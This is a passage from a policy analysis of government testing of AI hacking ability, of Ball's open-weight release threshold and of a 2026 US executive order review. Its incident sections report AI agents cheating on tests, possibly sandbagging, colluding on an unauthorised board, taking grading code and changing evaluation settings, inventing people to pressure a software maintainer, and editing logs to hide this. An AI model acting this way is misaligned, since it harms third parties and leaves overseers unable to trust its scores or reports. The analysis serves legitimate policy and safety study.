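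AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This seems right for the task it tested, since better scaffolds and bigger budgets would probably improve the results. The test shows that a model without safeguards can do a long piece of skilled intrusion work, against sensible defences that nobody is monitoring, for less than $200. The lack of a security team in the test is a smaller caveat for the many organisations that have no one watching their networks at night than it would be for a large bank.

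### How fast the ability is growing

AISI estimates the speed of progress from its puzzles. For each one it records how long a human expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits a curve to the results of the best models over time:

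time horizon after t months = starting time horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Time horizons grow about 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. At the faster rate, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year.

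Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above even that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six puzzles that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The set has no harder puzzles, so AISI cannot tell where the model's limit is, or whether the two models mark a one-off jump or a faster trend.

The estimate includes only six long puzzles, and AISI has little human timing data for them. AISI also limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, which understates what the newest models can do. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, and without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The estimate does not depend heavily on any single model, since leaving any one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

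Other groups get similar figures. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement is reassuring, but Lyptus used METR's method and AISI's is similar, so all three estimates could have the same faults. All three groups measure success on separate tasks, which might grow faster than success against a defended network.

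Tests used for oversight can be out of date by the time they are first used. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, about as long as the estimated doubling time, and it was already out of date when AISI first used it.

### Why a score can be wrong

Elicitation can fail when testers put in too little effort, and a low token limit alone can cause this. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of AISI's longest puzzles under the token limit, but it succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed it. The scaffold can matter just as much. The Next Web reports that adding a cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's ranking of which models were most dangerous.

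Once every new model gets full marks, a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Zero Energy is already nearly saturated. AISI can still use it to compare the two Astra models by time and cost, but not by success rate.

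**Contamination.** A model may score well because it saw the answers in its training data or looked them up during the test. When CAISI reviewed attempts by the models it tested on the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used solutions posted online in three cases and o3 had in one. Testing models on new tasks is a good check. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap may come partly from memory and partly from harder flaws, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these causes. The lower score is more useful to a regulator because defenders have had the least time to fix new flaws.

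Models also break the rules of tests in other ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models AISI checked for this tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. A forbidden shortcut may still be skilful hacking, so testers have to read what the model did before deciding whether to count it.

**Recognising the test.** A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). This does not show that the model held back on hacking tasks, and it was clearly not holding back much on Zero Energy, which it solved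 12 times out of 12. The worry is greater when a model that is good at spotting tests scores just below a threshold, because officials cannot assume that it did its best.

### Tests that reached real targets

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

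The break-in at Hugging Face in July was worse. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills at the time, and the agents found new vulnerabilities during the attack, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. By OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also got into the company's own research computers on 19 July, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, actions that can let an agent corrupt its own score.

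Government testers had an incident in the same month. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

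AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped, and it had switched off the filters against misuse. Nothing was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But AISI admits this is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

A law that requires more testing would therefore also create more chances for accidents like these, unless it set conditions for the testers. AISI now wants to restrict internet access, monitor evaluations as they run and check that every task has a permitted solution. But a model without internet access may perform worse in tests than it would for real attackers, who can download tools and look things up.

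### CAISI's results, resources and legal standing

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In 2026 the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Terrill (2026), *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. NIST's web page for the body is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though news items on the page still call it CAISI.

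CAISI combines the results of many tasks into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving it, the stronger one has about a 91% chance.

The scale's reliability depends on the tasks used to produce the scores. In its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI based the hacking score on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts.

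CAISI tests American models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the current administration's priorities. NIST says CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The NSA is responsible for the classified benchmark behind the June executive order.

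IFP, a think tank, calculates that CAISI has about $15 million for this work in the 2026 financial year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split evenly over two years. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

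CAISI's position within the government is also weak. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the three new testing agreements off its website without explanation. Transformer writes that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. On 26 June US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the national cyber director and the White House science office about reports of this order. The Kimi K3 evaluation came out later, so the halt was not permanent. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the evaluation does not show that CAISI is free to publish unwelcome findings about an American one.

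CAISI currently operates under a decision by the Commerce Secretary, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. Congress could give it a firmer basis by writing it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to do this and thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

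## A release threshold set by the best open-weight model

Dean Ball's essay calling for a legible and bounded state role also sketched a way to decide which models a company may release immediately. The two-paragraph sketch leaves several things open, but it is specific enough to state as a rule and test on numbers. Ball meant it only for the next few months. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, a company it would restrict. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team.

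### The rule step by step

CAISI, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies would write the tests. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. Testers measure a single ability, the discovery of software vulnerabilities.
2. They score three versions of the new model: a helpful-only version with no safeguards, a version with only the safeguards that training has built into the model, and the full product, which adds system-level safeguards such as filters.
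3. They average the three scores, with or without weights.
4. They score the best open-weight model in the world. The government may not set its threshold below this score, and must raise the threshold whenever a better open model pushes the score past it.
5. If the new model's average is above the threshold, the company has to stagger the release, giving the model to chosen users first and the public later. Otherwise it can release the model immediately, however much the model has improved at everything else.

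As a formula, the new model's score is

S = w₁H + w₂M + w₃F, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

where H is the score of the helpful-only version, M the score with model-level safeguards and F the score of the full product. The threshold is

T = max(A, O)

where O is the score of the best open-weight model and A is the level at which officials consider the risk unacceptable. The company staggers the release if S > T. Ball calls the open-weight score the "absolute floor", which leaves room for a higher A, but he does not explain how to choose one.

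He also does not explain how to score the open model. Averaging its three versions would make little sense, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. So O should be the open model's score without safeguards.

### An invented example

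Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 and officials have set no higher threshold. A company's new model scores 80 without safeguards, 50 with model-level safeguards and 10 with all of them. The plain average is 46.7, so the company has to stagger the release. If officials instead use weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is

0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 36

and the model goes out at once. Now suppose somebody publishes an open model that scores 50. The plain average of 46.7 is no longer above the threshold, so the first result changes too.

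| Weights for H, M and F | Score | Best open model at 40 | Best open model at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 46.7 | Stagger | Release |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 36 | Release | Release |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 57 | Stagger | Stagger |

The model is the same in every row, but its score could be anything from 10 to 80 depending on the weights, so whoever chooses the weights decides the outcome. If officials choose them after seeing the three scores, they can get whichever answer they want. They would need to publish the weights beforehand for the rule to be legible in Ball's sense.

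One reasonable way to choose the weights is to treat them as probabilities. The first would be the chance that an attacker gets the model with no working safeguards, through theft or a very effective jailbreak, and the last would be the chance that every safeguard holds. S would then be the attacker's expected ability. But these chances differ a lot between developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but even a much smaller difference would make it wrong to use the same weights for every developer. Alternatively, testers could try to jailbreak the model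 while they score M and F, so that the scores reflect weak safeguards.

An average can also hide a dangerous worst case. A second invented model that scores 47, 47 and 46 has the same plain average as the first, 46.7. Its safeguards do almost nothing, but it has little dangerous capability for them to block. The first model is far more dangerous if its safeguards fail, and one published jailbreak can make them fail for many attackers. A separate limit on H would catch this risk, and so would judging H and F separately instead of averaging them.

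### What restricting a closed model gains

If a hospital runs software with a serious flaw, and a model anyone can download can find it, holding back an equally capable closed model won't protect the hospital, because the attacker will use the open one. Holding it back may even hurt the hospital if its staff would have used the closed model to find the flaw first. This is the main argument for a relative threshold, one that depends on what people can already get. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open releases, which add little risk if they only repeat abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

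*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out, however, that far fewer people have the hardware to run a leading model than can download its files. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. But attackers can rent access from companies that host open models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Hardware requirements therefore seem a weak reason to ignore open models.

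Ball's threshold leaves out public closed models, although people can already use them too. He mentions that the White House did not object when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, even though the model did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's expert puzzles. Leaving such models out is reasonable because OpenAI can improve the filters on GPT-5.5 or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

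Under Ball's rule, if officials set no higher threshold, a closed model at the frontier would wait at most about as long as the best open models lag behind closed ones, and less if good safeguards lowered its average. In July 2026 AISI put that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. An attraction of the rule is that its restrictions end on their own, but when they end depends on companies that are mostly in China.

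Those companies might stop publishing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described both Washington and Beijing as preparing to rein in open models. In October China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If better open models stopped appearing, O would stop rising, and a closed model above it could wait indefinitely for release. Ball's rule would need a separate time limit to prevent that.

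### Which test sets the threshold

Testers already make the comparison that Ball's rule needs. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI got the same result on its short puzzles, but on its simulated networks GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. A government using the puzzles would therefore set a higher threshold than one using the networks.

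The difference is larger for GLM-5.3. By Zhipu's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, it scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. The think tank R Street gives Mythos Preview's score as 83.1. If the US government had adopted Ball's rule with CyberGym as the test, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards once Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, unless officials had set a higher threshold. Gaps of a point or so mean little, especially between scores from different testers, but a gap that small would have decided whether the rule allowed the release.

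Results differ on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 but well behind the two closed models. The month before, British and American testers had used the same benchmark for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

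Ball's phrase "cyber vulnerability discovery" suggests a test like CyberGym, although R Street describes CyberGym as a test of reproducing vulnerabilities, which should be easier than finding unknown ones. Ball also describes Mythos as stringing several bugs together into an exploit, the skill that most worried Anthropic. A rule meant for models like Mythos should therefore test exploit building as well. It should probably compare models on each skill separately, so that an open model that is good at finding flaws doesn't raise the threshold for exploiting them.

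Very easy tests would make the rule useless. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites a test of offensive hacking knowledge on which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90%. If that score were the threshold, even a perfect score would exceed it by less than ten points.

### Open models that raise the threshold themselves

An open model cannot fail Ball's test once it is on the internet, because its own score has become the threshold. Officials would have to test it before release and compare it with the previous best open model. Ball apparently wants this for American companies, since he refers to developers of "either open- or closed-weight models". He proposes no equivalent test for foreign companies, which make the strongest open models.

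The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

A reader of Ball's essay pointed out a loophole. A company that cares only about profit and has a new model above the threshold could take an old, generally weak model, train it intensively on hacking and publish the weights. The threshold would rise, the company could sell its new model immediately, and the old one would be too weak at everything else to take away customers. Alternatively, the company could publish the new model's weights. That could be profitable if the model runs well only on chips that few customers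 have, or if waiting would cost more than the lost sales. In both cases, the rule would have encouraged the company to give attackers a better tool that nobody can take back.

Testing open models before release blocks the simplest version of this, because the retrained model would itself be above the threshold and would have to wait, though a partner abroad could still publish it. It is less clear how easily a company could make a weak model good at hacking. If hacking skill comes mostly from general coding and reasoning ability, as Anthropic's researchers believe, extra training can improve it only to a limited extent. But the company needs only a high score, which is easier to get than real skill if it knows the test. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, though the weights and the threshold could still be public.

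Moonshot has adopted a rule that looks like Ball's in reverse. AsiaOne quotes the company as saying that it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot removed security-related material from the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. The reduction is modest, and the released model is still much better at exploit tasks than Kimi K3. Moonshot justifies the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

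The two rules could work together. A closed model would go to defenders first and then to the public, and an open model of similar ability would follow only after that. But Moonshot's comparison leaves out safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. The public had only Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. So K3.1 Pro probably increased what an ordinary attacker can do, even if it did not extend the frontier of model capabilities.

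### A threshold tied to harm

Under both rules, the permitted level of hacking ability rises as open models improve, even if defences do not. If every hospital stopped installing patches tomorrow, the threshold would still go up. A relative threshold can be used to judge whether holding back one more model would help, but not whether the models already available are safe.

Under an absolute threshold, officials would decide how much additional damage is tolerable, estimate what level of ability would cause it given current defences, and restrict any model above that level. In the invented example, an absolute threshold of 45 would still restrict the model with a plain average of 46.7 after the open model had reached 50. Officials could raise the threshold when organisations patched faster and lower it if defences got worse.

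*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting such thresholds conservatively, for example halfway to human-expert level, especially for models whose developers plan to publish the weights. If the margin of error around a score overlaps the threshold, testers should collect more data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies commonly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but often leave out a safety margin.

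Nobody knows how to convert a test score into an amount of damage, and people disagree about what the evidence from GLM-5.3 shows. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release, so an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine". Critical vulnerability disclosures then came in a wave that people called "Black October". Revisiting the claim a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

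The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders find and report flaws too. Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. This shows that the ability is real, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. So far there is no good count of how often attackers have carried out such attacks with open models, and two months is a short time to judge by. An absolute threshold just below Mythos Preview might have either prevented serious harm or delayed useful software for little benefit.

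Ball's formula can allow for both kinds of threshold, with A as the level tied to harm. As long as A is higher than O, expected harm decides which models companies must hold back. Once an open model passes A, the best open model sets the threshold, because restricting closed models no longer achieves much. But anyone can then download a model with an ability that officials have called unacceptable. Officials should treat that as an emergency for defence and provide money and staff for patching.

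Banning open models at that point would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its analysis because the material contained real attack commands. Uren reports that the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

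### Too many tests, too little time

Ball saw "fundamental problems" with his scheme. He expected the number of risk categories to grow enormously and safeguards to become more varied and complex, all of which testers would have to measure quickly. He doubted that CAISI could do this alone on its small budget, and wanted private bodies to share the work. He also thought the job was a poor fit for CAISI's parent, NIST, which is not a regulator.

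Suppose officials set thresholds in eight categories instead of one. Each new model would need 24 sets of tests instead of three, because each of its three versions must be tested in every category. Testers would also have to keep eight open-weight scores up to date. More models would be delayed too. If a typical model has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold in any one category, and the categories are independent, its chance of exceeding at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Officials could try to combine the categories into one overall risk score, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little research on whether the usual methods for adding up risks work for advanced AI.

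Building tests quickly enough is already a problem for hacking alone. If a test took as long to build as AISI's Zero Energy range, a government that started work when a new ability first appeared might finish around the time anyone could download a model with that ability.

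## The US review of models with advanced cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after Ball's essay appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a US government review. It also focuses on hacking ability and gives chosen defenders early access to the strongest models, but unlike Ball's scheme, it uses a secret threshold with no stated link to open-weight models. The order gave the agencies 60 days to build the test and the procedure around it.

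### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order starts with a classified benchmark of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the job of building it. The NSA protects government systems and gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps protect infrastructure such as power grids. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, so the NSA will probably do most of the technical work.

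The agencies must consult NIST on the design, but the order does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. The omission is odd because CAISI had the most relevant experience among the unclassified agencies. It had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

A model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it refers to setting the threshold, but commentators generally assume that the director also decides which models are above it.

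The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn that the NSA has designated its model. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that companies cannot opt out of this step, and quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who objects to "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". The NSA can only test models it can access, and before release that usually requires the developer's cooperation. After release, the NSA can test the model as an ordinary customer, but only the version with safeguards.

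Everything after the designation is voluntary:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners together. These are organisations that get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

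The order has no step where the government approves or rejects a model. Even if officials find that a model can break into almost any computer system, the developer may still release it on schedule.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

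### When the 30 days run

The government's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many summaries instead place the 30 days before public release. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes companies as having up to 30 days to submit a model before its public release.

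Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 12 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and hospitals and ten weeks before the public. If the 30 days counted back from public release, the government would get it on 13 October, when the banks and hospitals had already been using it for 12 days. If officials found something alarming, they would have to ask those organisations to stop using it.

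Counting from public release also obscures the fact that the delay could exceed 30 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, or how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered. However, 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer the government five days.

At a White House meeting in August, officials encouraged companies to share models that are as close as possible to public release, according to people who spoke to Axios. Testing a near-final version is more accurate, since a model can improve a lot in the last months before release. British testers, for instance, got much better results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the first version they tried. But a company that learns of a problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it and strong commercial reasons not to delay the launch.

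### The framework of August 2026

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, which is supposed to turn these few paragraphs into a procedure. It went through the framework with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what is publicly known about the contents comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

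This differs from the order, in which the only trigger is hacking ability and the developer's plans for the weights are irrelevant. Some invented models show how far apart the two could be:

| Model | Order | Framework, by Axios's account |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model that leads in hacking and most other skills | Covered | Covered |
| A closed model that leads in biology but is poor at hacking | Not covered | Covered if officials see a national security risk |
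| A closed hacking tool that is weak at everything else | Covered | Depends on whether one skill can make a model state-of-the-art |
| A closed model that passed the hacking threshold a year ago and has since fallen behind | Covered | Probably not covered |
| An open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed one | Covered | Excluded |

The biology row matters most to anyone who wants the review to stay narrow. If "national security risks" has replaced the hacking test, officials can extend the review to biology, codebreaking or anything else without a new order. But Axios was reporting what people remembered from a meeting, and the full text may still require a model to meet the NSA's threshold first. In that case the framework would cover fewer models than the order, because its extra conditions would only exclude models.

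The framework excludes open models, and people at the briefings told Axios that it also explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. On the day companies heard about it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

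The exemption seems backwards as a security measure. Nobody can recall published weights, so an American developer of open models needs a test before release more than OpenAI does, and the framework doesn't offer one. The exemption makes sense as industrial policy, and a voluntary American review would do little about the strongest open models, which come from China.

The framework's rules for handling models during the review are more reassuring. They would limit which employees can use a model, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. These precautions are worth the trouble because a stolen model would not have its filters.

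Axios also reports that various officials will take part in the review, rather than a single office or agency, while the order gives the key determination to the NSA director. The two accounts are consistent if the director decides which models are covered and a wider group examines them, but then it is unclear where a company should complain if the review goes wrong.

### The companies and models involved

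Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August. The government has not said which companies agreed to submit their models, and attending the meeting does not mean that a company agreed.

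*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, argues that companies have reasons to join even without such pressure, because the government helps decide who gets early access. It also quotes a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that the leading American companies will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

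The government saw several models before the framework existed. Forlini lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned to the market after the company had worked with officials on their security; OpenAI's GPT-5.6, launched on 9 July; and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said on 21 July it had made available to the government before release.

After that, the best evidence comes from a list of documents that the government refused to release. The list includes 28 records, nearly all emails, informing AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) dates them from 25 June to 17 September. So the government was treating at least one model as covered, and it continued to clear partners for several weeks after the framework was finished. The list's descriptions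 of the records do not name any model or company.

The first of these messages went out more than five weeks before the deadline for the benchmark and the framework. The NSA may have set its threshold early, or officials may have used the label "covered" before they had a finished test, in which case the first "covered" models were the ones that officials were worried about.

The White House has since added other arrangements. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported at the end of September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Neither report identifies which models the cyber review covers. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions*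 (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models it covers and whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, but the results do not show whether the institute had the model before launch.

### How much of the review needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A realistic hacking benchmark might contain unpatched flaws in real software, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Even without such flaws, the choice of tasks could show which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible. Developers could also train their models on published questions, and familiarity with old tasks may already have inflated GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench.

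The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. A company that knew the threshold and roughly what the test contained could adjust its model, or the version it submitted, to score just below it. But publishing the number alone would reveal very little about how to break into anything. Universities publish an exam's pass mark but keep the questions secret, so students still have to learn the subject.

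There is little reason to keep the procedure secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long officials have to answer a developer, how they choose trusted partners or who hears a complaint. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, but a White House official told Axios in August that the government would not broadcast documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

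Secrecy about the procedure leaves researchers, policymakers and American allies guessing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it also favours the big companies that have read the rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Sources told Axios that companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so many small companies should not be affected. The disadvantage is greatest for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders and has to plan a launch, arrange funding and reassure customers without knowing whether it will face a review.

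Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If one bank gets a powerful model months before another, the second bank cannot tell whether officials had a good reason. Allen, writing for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, adds that the administration has previously retaliated against AI companies for refusing to allow certain uses of their technology.

The NSA's benchmark could also have serious faults that only the people allowed to see it would be able to notice. Outsiders know about comparable faults in two other evaluations because the testers' work became public. A set-up mistake made Britain's Zero Energy test easier than intended, and a cheap add-on overturned Booz Allen's ranking of dangerous models.

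Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which the government keeps the detailed tests classified but publishes a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. A capability screen looks like the better choice because more efficient training methods keep making compute a less reliable guide. For instance, the government could announce that it will review any model that solves more than half of a public set of exploit tasks. Developers could run those tasks themselves, and the classified tests would still decide the result of the review. The screen would need frequent updates as models improved.

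### The lawsuit over the records

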